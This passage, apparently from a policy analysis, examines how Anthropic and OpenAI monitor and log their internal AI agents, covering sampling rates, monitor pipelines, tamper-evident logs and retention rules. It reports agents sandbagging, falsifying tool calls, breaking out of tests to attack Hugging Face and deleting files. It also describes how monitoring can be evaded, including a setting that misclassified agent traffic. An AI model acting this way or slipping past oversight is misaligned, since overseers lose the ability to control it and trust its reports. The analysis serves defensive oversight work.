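Another approach is to have two teams compile the list separately and compare the results. Say the first team finds 400 batches of sessions and the second finds 300, of which 240 are also on the first list. The first team has found 80% of the second team's batches. If it found the same share of all batches, there are about 500 in total. The two lists together contain 460, which leaves about 40 that neither team found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, but in practice a batch that is hard for one team to find is often hard for the other, so the true number of missing batches is likely to be higher than 40.

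In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR in effect made a second list by accident, and they found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. If Anthropic published how much the two lists overlapped, outsiders could roughly estimate how many transcripts were missing from both.

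## What Anthropic and OpenAI log and review of their own agents

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was unusual. Anthropic and OpenAI normally rely on monitors, AI models that read part of the agents' activity and flag anything suspicious for a person to check. Both companies have published descriptions of this monitoring, and Anthropic's are much more detailed.

### Anthropic's monitoring in February 2026

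Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes monitoring built mainly around Claude Code, then the most widely used internal tool that let its models act directly. The employee using Claude Code was the first check, because it usually asked for approval before running a command outside the user's list of allowed commands. Anthropic considered this check weak because almost all the requests were harmless, so users had grown careless, and most users approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

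For more than 90% of employees, an offline monitor running on Claude Opus 4.5 later examined at least 10% of code edits and commands. It also looked at the other actions in the session, so if it picked the thirtieth command, it saw the previous 29 too. It therefore read more than 10% of actions, though Anthropic didn't say how much more.

The monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed common false alarms and summarised the remaining transcripts. A specialist in AI control, the study of keeping AI systems safe even if they try to evade oversight, then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

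A "fairly small minority" of employees had opted out of the monitor. Anthropic gave the example of staff who used Claude Code with user data, which required privacy protections that the monitor couldn't yet provide. That is a good reason, but an agent with access to user data can also do more harm than most. The opt-out applied to the monitor, so Anthropic may still have kept these employees' transcripts.

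Other agents had less consistent protection. Staff increasingly ran agents with little supervision, and only some of these ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. The most common of these agents had their own monitors, but Anthropic had not yet designed or tested those monitors to catch the kinds of sabotage its report covered.

Anthropic tested the Claude Code monitor on staged transcripts in which an agent did something harmful. The monitor caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks, all 37 attacks in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 others. It also caught all five real sessions that staff had edited to include harmful actions. The tests left out the Sonnet filter that came after the monitor, so they didn't measure how many of the attacks would have reached a person.

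Anthropic used its judgement to decide whether and how to follow up on problems. It was more likely to assign a team to a major problem, and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well its investigations caught misaligned models, and thought the investigations might miss subtle cases "where there isn't a smoking gun".

### What had changed by August

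The August report, in the passages thezvi quotes, describes two monitors. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning and tool calls. The other also reads the prompt, meaning everything the agent received, such as the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps. A monitor may need those instructions to determine whether somebody asked for a deletion, as in the 03:12 case. The second monitor therefore reads everything the first one flags, as well as samples of its own.

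| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use covered | Claude Code | Common agent tools, plus small samples of other internal traffic |
| People covered | More than 90% of employees | "Most internal users" |
| Monitor models | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 |
| Transcripts that researchers read each week | About 20 | About 50 |
| Exempt use | Employees who opted out, for example over user data | Some non-coding use, most of it still logged |

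Anthropic had clearly widened its monitoring, but the two reports can't be compared exactly. "Most" could mean 95% of users or 60%. The main sampling rate rose from at least 10% to 25%, but the February rate applied to all code edits and commands, while the August rate applied only to tool calls that might have a serious effect. Researchers read more than twice as many transcripts as before, but if agent activity grew faster than that, they read a smaller share of it.

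The privacy explanation from February doesn't obviously apply to the non-coding use exempted in August, and thezvi quotes no other explanation. Since Anthropic still logs most of that use, the more serious gap is the activity it neither logged nor monitored, such as the session behind the deleted jobs.

The monitors look for deception, serious violations of what the user wanted, deliberate sabotage, weakened security and attempts by an agent to make itself or others harder to observe. thezvi would also flag anything a monitor can't explain, arguing that confusing behaviour is often the first sign of a new problem. That would probably produce many more false alarms, but it might have helped detect the agents that quietly held back in Anthropic's training-data experiment.

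In February, people reviewed code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, with a Claude model as an additional check. The August report describes automated review by Opus 4.8, and thezvi infers from this that humans no longer do most internal code reviews.

### What the 0.2% rate applies to

The 0.2% sampling rate (one in 500) in the August report applies to a leftover category, so it is not the share of all agent sessions that Anthropic reviews. In the table below, "API traffic" means requests that programs send directly to a model.

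| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent tools | Agent's output | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Agent's output | 5% |
| Potentially serious tool calls from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
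| All traffic | Prompt and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

Claude Code sessions would mostly fall under the higher rates. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from agent tools reaches the fuller monitor at some point. The share exceeds 25% partly because this monitor also receives everything the other monitor flags, and presumably because each new prompt repeats earlier steps of the session.

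ai.rud.is also writes that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. None of Anthropic's own posts confirms this, and it is doubtful for at least one incident. The same article identifies the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos 5 as the main reason for the higher rating, but the institute ran that evaluation itself, so it is hard to see why its traffic would count as internal.

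Anthropic admits in its August 31 post that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress who had questioned Anthropic about the incidents, wrote in a critical letter that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

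### The chance that a monitor reads at least one session

If a monitor samples each session independently with probability 0.2%, it misses any given session with probability 0.998. It misses all of *k* related sessions with probability 0.998^*k*, so the chance that it samples at least one is 1 − 0.998^*k*.

To catch a harmful session, the monitor has to read and flag it, and the later filter has to pass it on. The last column of the next table assumes, purely for illustration, that the monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions it reads and that the filter passes on half of those. The chance per session then falls from 0.2% to 0.09%.

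| Related harmful sessions | Monitor reads at least one | A person receives at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| 100 | About 18% | About 9% |
| 1,000 | About 86% | About 59% |

Sampling 0.2% of sessions is nearly useless for catching a harm that takes one session, but fairly good for catching a pattern that repeats a thousand times. Anthropic says that each of its cybersecurity incidents involved a single Claude instance, and that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents. A monitor sampling at this rate would almost certainly have missed any one of those sessions. About 1,200 OpenAI agents used the improvised message board in July, and the same monitor would have had about a 91% chance of reading at least one of their sessions.

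Part of Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe is, roughly, that a misaligned model would have to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where monitors can see them, and staff would notice at least one and respond. The chance of catching at least one attempt does rise with the number of monitored attempts, as long as the monitor recognises them. thezvi doubts that it would, because the dangerous kind of misalignment might look much like the minor misbehaviour that staff already detect and tolerate. In that case, reading more sessions wouldn't help much.

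The calculation also depends on what the company samples. If it samples 0.2% of individual requests, the monitor would have about a 45% chance of reading at least one request from a 300-request session, and a request from late in the session would normally contain much of what came before. If it instead samples 0.2% of accounts, the monitor reads either all of an account's sessions or none of them, so a thousand sessions under one account have the same 0.2% chance of being read as a single session.

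### Why the unread transcripts still matter

A low sampling rate limits how soon a company notices a problem, but it need not limit what investigators can learn afterwards. If an agent quietly altered test results in 1,000 sessions, a monitor sampling 0.2% of sessions would read two of them on average, and might flag one. If the company kept every transcript, investigators could search the rest for the name of the altered file and find out when the changes began and who launched the sessions. If it kept only the sampled transcripts, they would have two and could not tell whether the other 998 sessions existed.

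Investigators can also start from something the monitor did not cover, such as a complaint or a missing folder. Having a model read every session as it happens takes a lot of computing power. Storing the text takes far fewer resources, so it makes sense for a company to log everything even if it can monitor only part of it.

The company also has to keep transcripts long enough to trace a problem back to its start. If an agent misbehaves in ten sessions a day and a monitor reads 0.2% of sessions, or one in 500, the monitor will take 50 days on average to read one of the bad sessions. A company that deleted transcripts after 30 days would by then have lost those from the first 20 days of the problem, including the session where it began. Logging also would not have stopped the agent from altering results in the meantime.

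### Losses between the monitor and the reviewer

According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's August pipeline cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. The filter has to be strict to leave few enough flags for researchers to read. If the monitors still raised 10,000 flags a week, as in February, and nearly all were false, about 54 would remain, close to the 50 or so transcripts that researchers now read. But the filter also discards real problems, and in two of Anthropic's tests it discarded most of them. thezvi worries more about a filter that makes the same mistake every time than about random losses, because a repeated problem would eventually get past a filter that errs at random.

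Human reviewers can also make mistakes. In its work on training environments, which is separate from the monitoring of employees' agents, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Flawed environments stayed in training longer as a result.

Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring misses some agent activity, that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict what it misses, and that there are simple ways to disable it. Anthropic left the details out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. That seems sensible, though it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name the ones it had withheld. This is mildly reassuring, but less so if a model had a reason to hide what it knew.

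A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic wrote that none was as severe as the ones it already knew about. It is also unclear how much of the system such tests have covered. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7 and corrected it three days later to clarify that outside or internal testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it.

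### Anthropic's changes since the August report

The biggest change is that Anthropic now monitors evaluations as they run with a classifier, a model that sorts activity into allowed and suspicious. If an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model being trained to evade it. At the end of August, some high-risk training environments were still on hold pending staff review.

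Blocking is much faster than offline review, which happens after a harmful command has run. But a false alarm then stops legitimate work, so a company is likely to reserve blocking for a narrower set of actions. For most other internal use, Anthropic expanded offline monitoring instead.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets January 1, 2027 as the target for "moving toward" the "eyes on everything" state described in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The date is helpful, but partial progress would be enough to count as "moving toward" that state, and the target's scope depends on which development activities Anthropic counts as critical. The company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so it would have little time to catch up if it missed the target.

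The same document reports that Anthropic now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic, the text that passes to and from its models. It introduced the signatures while building a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular model. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. If the company stores them with the text, they could help an investigator check whether someone altered a transcript, but they would not show who launched the session or why.

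### OpenAI's wider monitoring after July

OpenAI's earlier published monitoring, like Anthropic's, focused on internal coding agents. OpenAI's main evidence that its monitor worked was that the monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour. An employee watching an agent fix a bug would probably notice a deleted folder, but not a subtle change to a file they never opened.

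The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, where OpenAI did not yet monitor their reasoning. So both companies monitored everyday coding most closely, while the worst known break-ins of 2026 came from tests. This was partly reasonable, since coding agents touch the company's own systems every day and people expected tests to be isolated, but it meant that little monitoring was in place when the isolation failed.

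In August 2026 OpenAI set out a plan that should close much of this gap. It called for a common monitoring baseline across the company, chain-of-thought monitoring of every workload connected to tools, and notice within 30 minutes. Basing monitoring on tool access is better than basing it on the product, because a test agent with a command line can do as much damage as a coding agent with one. Monitoring all such workloads would also avoid the single-session problem that comes with sampling, as long as the monitor can detect misbehaviour.

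Notice within thirty minutes comes too late to prevent a single bad command, but it would have been very useful in July, when the main intrusion lasted days. But early notice only helps if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue after the alert in June.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several controls as in place. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. These measures make an escape less likely and would shorten one that happened, but none of them is a record of what an agent did. The 35 seconds also exclude the time a monitor takes to flag the problem and a person takes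 to decide on a halt. If flagging took the full 30 minutes and the decision another ten, the agent would have had more than 40 minutes before it was stopped.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies known to have published information about offline monitoring of their internal agents, according to a 2026 study from a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. By that account, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published which agents they monitor, how much of the activity a monitor reads or who follows up.

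METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an outside pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta took part. Google and Meta may have monitoring as good as Anthropic's, or better. Anthropic has disclosed the most faults of the four, but it would be unfair to treat it as the worst for that reason.

### What the GovAI study wants companies to publish

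The GovAI study argues that outsiders can't judge how well offline monitoring works from what Anthropic and OpenAI have released. It asks companies to report four figures:

- the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of internal use;
- the share of staged attacks that get through every filter and reach a human reviewer;
- the share of those attacks that the reviewer escalates;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

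It also calls on them to make the staged attacks resemble what a misaligned model might do, since otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

The first three figures are most useful together. If a company monitors 25% of some activity, 60% of staged attacks in the monitored part reach a reviewer, and the reviewer escalates 80% of those, the overall chance of catching an attack is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 12%. Publishing only the 80% would make the company's monitoring look far better than it is. Anthropic's February figures had this problem because they covered the monitor but not the filter behind it. By August the company was also publishing the filter's results, including the poor ones, and its table of sampling rates provides much of the information needed for the first figure.

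The best argument against publishing is that a detailed breakdown of coverage could help a misaligned model or a malicious employee find where monitoring is sparse. This is a real concern for the first figure but a much weaker one for the other three, which measure how good the monitoring is without revealing where it is absent. A company could also give the full breakdown to outside reviewers and publish an average.

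### METR's verdict in October

Outside reviewers saw more than the public did for METR's October 20, 2026 review (by Jurkovic and colleagues) of Anthropic's misalignment assessment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

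METR also concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Outsiders can't check those examples, but METR had seen them and had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Its judgement concerns July, before Anthropic extended its monitoring and added the classifier for tests, so the monitoring may be stronger now. The models have improved too, and if the risk seemed low mainly because their abilities were limited, Anthropic will have to depend more on its monitoring as they become more capable.

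## Proposed standards for agent logs

A company whose monitors miss an incident can still investigate it later if it kept the right records. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose what those records should contain and how to protect them. Most deal with agents that serve customers rather than agents an AI company runs on its own clusters.

### What the proposals ask companies to keep

Ezell and colleagues match the records to their three groups of causes. For system factors, investigators need the system prompt, logs from each component of the scaffolding and a change log for every model version. In the hypothetical deletion at 03:12, a change log might show that an update the week before had removed a confirmation step. For contextual factors, they need the instructions, whatever the agent read, and details of each tool, such as its version, the credentials the agent used and the tool's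 state before and after use. For cognitive errors, the main evidence is the agent's reasoning, outputs and actions.

Under one proposal, companies would store complete inputs and outputs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. Agents with riskier tasks or tools, such as those that can buy things from a user's account, could have a longer period from the start. The proposal is for developers and for businesses that offer agents to outside users. In these cases the evidence is often scattered. For example, the developer may hold the agent's reasoning while only the user knows what permissions the agent had. An AI company that uses its own agents is developer, deployer and user at once, so it can keep all of this evidence itself.

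Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability: authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, during a session and afterwards. Logs should record more of the agent's reasoning than Ezell and colleagues ask for, including plans it rejected and how the material it read influenced its decisions. They should also be tamper-evident, so that people can detect later changes. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent, which would cover sub-agents. The principle sets no retention period, and a list of rejected plans would still be the agent's own account of its reasoning.

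*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) covers a model's whole life, from its training data to the repairs after an incident. In its design, small programs capture events as they happen, a store keeps them in order, and auditors can search them and check for alterations. Its most useful idea for AI companies is to log human decisions alongside technical events. Each approval or waiver (a limited exemption from a rule) has an owner, a reason and a scope. With such records, an investigator could look up who approved restarting OpenAI's tests on July 7, or who had exempted the Anthropic employee from logging, if anyone had. However, the worked examples are a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing tool. The standard fields identify the model, dataset and deployment but not the agent session, so a company would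 have to add a field for the session.

The closest thing to a technical convention is AIMS, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) compares AIMS with what an auditor would need. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. One is the action the agent requested, but AIMS doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum and show that an agent deleted something without showing what. AIMS is also unfinished and creates no legal duty. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) mentions another IETF draft, which defines a tamper-evident log format for agents but includes no evaluation of the format.

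Two papers focus on AI companies' internal use of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that companies disclose their safeguards for internal models, including any logging of interactions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access to agent logs, among other things. Both papers are mainly about what outsiders should learn rather than what a log entry should contain.

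Other proposals could miss much of the internal activity that caused trouble in 2026. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists logs of queries and infrastructure activity as evidence for auditors, but these logs come from production systems, so they could leave out a test cluster. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) limits its monitoring principles to systems already in production. A company writing a standard for its own agents would have to take most of the log's contents from papers about products and extend them to staff use, training and tests.

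### A sample log entry

Suppose that in the 03:12 case, the agent assigned to free disk space had started a sub-agent, which ran the delete command. A good log entry for that command might contain the following.

| Field | Sample value | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:12:07, step 41 | What happened, and in what order? |
| Session | A19-2 | Which session did it? |
| Parent session | A19 | Where did this session's task come from? |
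| Launching person | Engineer 8 | Who launched it? |
| Agent identity | Clean-up agent, acting for engineer 8 | Was it the agent or the engineer? |
| Model version | Model version 6.1, with its settings | Why did it act this way, and can investigators rerun it? |
| Instructions | "Delete all runs older than seven days" | What did someone ask it to do? |
| Tool call | Delete command with the full paths of 340 folders | What exactly did it try to do? |
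| Result | 340 folders deleted, no errors | What did the command report? |
| Approval | None; engineer 8 turned confirmations off at launch | Did a person allow it? |

The parent session makes the instructions useful here. Under A19, an investigator would find that the engineer asked to "clear out the old runs" and that the main agent came up with the seven-day limit. The vague request and the main agent's guess both contributed, while the sub-agent followed its instructions.

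The model's reasoning should have its own entry just before the tool call. The reasoning may help explain why the agent acted, and a separate entry makes clear which text the model wrote and which the scaffolding recorded. The full instructions need to appear only once, at the start of the session, as long as later entries refer to them.

Ezell and colleagues recommend anonymised user identifiers, which make sense for customers. For staff, the company needs a way to match each identifier to a name, or it can't establish who launched the agent. It could store the list of names separately and let only investigators open it.

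The scaffolding should write the tool call to the log before the command runs and add the result afterwards. If the agent or the server stops in between, the log still has a record of the attempt. An entry with no result means the outcome is unknown, so the investigator has to check the file server. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar compliance guidance, which says that systems should create records when events happen and not reconstruct them at the end.

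Approvals need evidence from outside the agent's program. In an invented case, Zhao and colleagues describe a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every email its agent sends outside the firm with an attachment. For one email, a separate authorisation server recorded an approval for that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. For another, the agent's log contained a confirmation in its chat window, but the authorisation server had no matching approval. Someone may have clicked "yes", but the email still broke the policy, which required an approval on the server. An auditor with only the agent's log could easily have accepted both emails.

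### Detecting changes to a log

An employee or an agent with enough access could edit the sample entry, for instance to reduce the number of deleted folders. A common way to make such edits visible is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find another text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint depends on both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

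h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, h_i is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0. In the following example, someone changes 340 to 300 in entry 2 after it was logged. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Original entry | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| r_1: lists 340 folders | h_1 = 7a3f | 7a3f |
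| r_2: deletes 340 folders | h_2 = c91e | 1d04 |
| r_3: reports success | h_3 = 52b8 | e670 |

The second fingerprint no longer matches, so an auditor knows that something changed. Replacing h_2 with the new value wouldn't hide the edit, because h_3 depends on h_2 and would then no longer match.

A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every fingerprint from the edit onwards and produce a consistent false chain. To catch this, someone else has to hold a copy of a later fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out more generally that if the operator has full control of a log, others still have to trust the operator. An AI company could send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night without revealing anything about its research.

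A hash chain also won't reveal that its newest entries are missing. If r_3 is missing, the first two entries still match their fingerprints. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this on a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. In a deliberately weakened version, which could answer before its records were safely on disk, the service lost the records of seven decisions in database crashes over five runs, but every chain still passed its check.

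The normal version saves each decision before returning it, and returns nothing if the save fails. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the record. When the service returns nothing, the company has to choose between blocking the tool call and letting it run with a marker showing the gap. Blocking seems right for a sensitive cluster, although a fault in the logging system would then stop every agent there.

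This protection reduces speed. On Shaw's laptop, one chain could handle about 58 decisions a second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. That could be too slow for a company with tens of thousands of agents on a single chain. Separate chains don't have to wait for one another, so each team or session could have its own. The company would then need a reliable list of the chains.

A hash chain can't reveal a session that nobody recorded. If another agent had been deleting folders at 03:05 with logging switched off, r_1, r_2, r_3 and their fingerprints would be the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for this reason. It protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that every event arrives.

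*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points, including calls to the model, tool calls and handovers between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. The numbering helps a little, but it covers only activity that passes through a recorder. The recorders also hold their own signing keys, out of the agents' reach. This would have been valuable at OpenAI, where a hash chain would have preserved the falsified tool calls along with the real ones.

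### Reconciliation: looking for unlogged sessions

To find sessions that left no transcript, a company has to start from records that the agents don't write. Reconciliation means matching the actions in those records with the logged sessions and counting the actions that have no match. For example, if a file server's log contains 2,000 deletions in one week, the company would count how many don't match any logged session.

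| What staff find | Deletions |
|---|---|
| The session identifier matches a logged tool call | 1,900 |
| No identifier, but the account, time and folder match a logged tool call | 60 |
| A person or an ordinary script did it | 28 |
| No explanation | 12 |

The 12 unexplained deletions might come from one unlogged session, from several, or from somebody who made them by hand and forgot. If they all happened within five minutes under one employee's account, staff would ask that employee first. Separate agent identities would make the deletions much easier to trace, because any deletion under an agent's identity without a matching session would indicate a missing record.

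Zhao and colleagues recommend matching agent logs and server logs in both directions. A tool call in an agent's log with no counterpart on the server may mean that the command failed, that the server lost its record or that somebody falsified the entry. Matching can also fail for ordinary reasons. In another invented example from Zhao and colleagues, an email has no identifier linking it to an approval, and the authorisation server lost its log for that hour during a storage move. An auditor has to report that they can't tell whether anyone approved that email.

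If Anthropic had run such a check on its cluster every day, it might have found the employee's unlogged agents before the deletion, because their earlier jobs would have appeared in the scheduler's records without matching sessions. The check would have worked only if the scheduler recorded enough detail to distinguish agents' jobs from people's.

Reconciliation covers only what the other systems record. If a server logs deletions but not reads, an unlogged agent can copy confidential files without adding to the leftover count. Comparing the agent logs with the amount of text the models processed would help detect this, because even an agent that only reads files has to call a model.

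### Logging where the models run

The servers that run the models are the best place to make logging the default. Every session has to send requests to them, whether an employee uses the official coding tool or a newly written script. The requests contain the instructions and earlier tool results, and the replies contain the reasoning and new tool calls. Logging at the server therefore captures most of the transcript, even if a tool's developer hasn't added logging.

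The server can't record whether a command ran or whether a person approved it, and it misses the last result if the session ends before the next request, so the scaffolding still has to record these. Staff may also use another company's model or run a downloadable model on their own hardware. Network logs can help detect use of another company's model, but an offline model on a laptop would probably not appear in any of these logs.

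The company should identify the sender from the login, not from a label that the sender's software can change. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, METR found during its work at Anthropic that changing one setting could cause the company's systems to misclassify agent traffic, making it much less likely to reach a monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

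Some work, such as work with customers' private data, will need exemptions. The waivers proposed by Ojewale and colleagues would suit these cases. A named person would approve each exemption for a stated reason, and it would expire on a fixed date. Even when the company doesn't store the text, it could keep a minimal entry with the session, person and time. Ordinary users should not be able to turn logging off, and a setting that disables a safety filter should not also disable logging, as one did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

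### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues don't recommend a specific default retention period. They give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

A thirty-day retention period would be too short for internal agents. Anthropic found the false murder tip after 72 days and one of its cybersecurity incidents after about seven months. Extending the period when an investigation opened would not have helped, because the transcripts would already have been deleted. A company could instead set different periods for different records, as in the illustrative figures below.

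| Record | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Transcripts from sensitive clusters, security tests and agents with internet access | Two years |
| Other transcripts | One year |
| List of sessions, with people, times, model versions and fingerprints | Five years |
| Anything connected with an open investigation | Until the investigation ends, or longer if its normal period has not expired |

The session list takes up little space, and investigators could use it to confirm that a session took place even if the company had deleted the transcript. The law may require the company to keep some of these records longer. The company also has to keep old model versions available if it wants to rerun sessions from two years ago.

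Deleting old text would break a hash chain that covers the text itself. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that an event can instead contain a hash, a redacted summary and a pointer to a fuller log with stricter access rules. The company can then delete the full text without breaking the chain. It should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the text, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check whether its hash matched.

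The cost of storage is probably the weakest objection to these standards. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched averaged one megabyte each, they would take up 481 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, a plausible price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $115,000 a year before backups. That is far less than the roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided for the six-day Hugging Face inquiry.

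A badly designed log that saves every request in full could cost far more, because each request usually repeats the session so far. In a session with 300 steps of equal length, it would store about 150 times as much text as a log that saves each step once. Searching can also get expensive, and Ojewale and colleagues expect companies to need tools to summarise and filter millions of records.

### Privacy, secrecy and lawsuits

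Staff privacy deserves more weight than storage. Employees may ask an agent to draft a complaint about a manager or explain a medical letter. If they think the manager can read these requests, they will reasonably avoid the company's tools. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and they prefer metadata to raw text. But a log with only names and times can't show why an agent acted. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and point out that people can sometimes recover identities from data stripped of names.

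Limiting access to the logs is better than recording less. The company could encrypt the full text, as *Agent Flight Recorder* does, and disclose individual events when an investigator needs them. Opening a transcript could require a stated reason and approval from someone outside the employee's chain of management, and the company could log every access. It should also promise not to use transcripts to judge people's performance. Even then, employees will have to trust the company to some extent, and automated monitors would read part of the text.

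Researchers may worry more about secrecy. A complete log gathers unreleased results, training methods and passwords in one place, which would make it attractive to a thief. Automatic redaction can remove passwords and keys before storage, but it should replace each one with a consistent code so that investigators can still tell when two sessions used the same credential. Matching credentials helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their incidents, and deleting the credentials entirely would have destroyed that evidence.

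Outsiders don't need the whole log. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues suggest giving the public broad summaries and keeping sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. For evaluators working inside a company, Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervision and limits on what they can take away. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. These rules would not stop every leak, but companies already trust the same secrets to employees who can leave for a competitor.

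A record can also help someone sue the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that logs everything may look worse in court than a competitor that logged nothing, which is a good argument for requiring all AI companies to keep similar records. A company acting alone can at least delete records on a fixed schedule and stop when it expects a legal claim. Logs can also help its defence. If Kiro had asked for approval before the deletion at Amazon and an engineer had agreed, a record of the exact question and answer would have been much stronger evidence than Amazon's statement.

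The objection about unlogged tools is harder to answer, because strict logging could drive some staff to use agents that the company can't monitor. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work and only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough and may be too high. They also don't show that logging caused the problem, since people often adopt unapproved tools that are quicker or better than the approved ones.

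AI companies can more easily log use of their newest unreleased models, because staff can reach those models only through the company's own servers. If those servers log every session by default, they will also record sessions run from homemade scripts. Use of other models is harder to log, so the approved tools need to be at least as convenient as the alternatives. Many employees will choose an outside agent they can start in ten seconds over an approved one that requires a form before every session. The logging system should therefore record the session, person, model and time automatically, so that employees type only their instructions to the agent.

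## Legal duties and outside investigators' access to records

The proposed logging standards are voluntary. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California or New York clearly requires an AI company to keep transcripts of everything its own agents do. The EU and California do require companies to report certain serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators read some of their internal records.

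### Reporting an incident and keeping the logs

Unlike a duty to report, which begins when a company learns that something has gone wrong, a duty to keep logs applies all the time. Even if a law had required Anthropic to report the deletion of its cluster jobs, the company could have said little about the cause because it had no transcript.

| Law | What companies must report | What records they must keep |
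|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Documentation of incidents; no explicit duty to log every session |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No general duty to keep agent logs |
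| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No general duty to keep agent logs |

### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An AI company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both the provider and the deployer.

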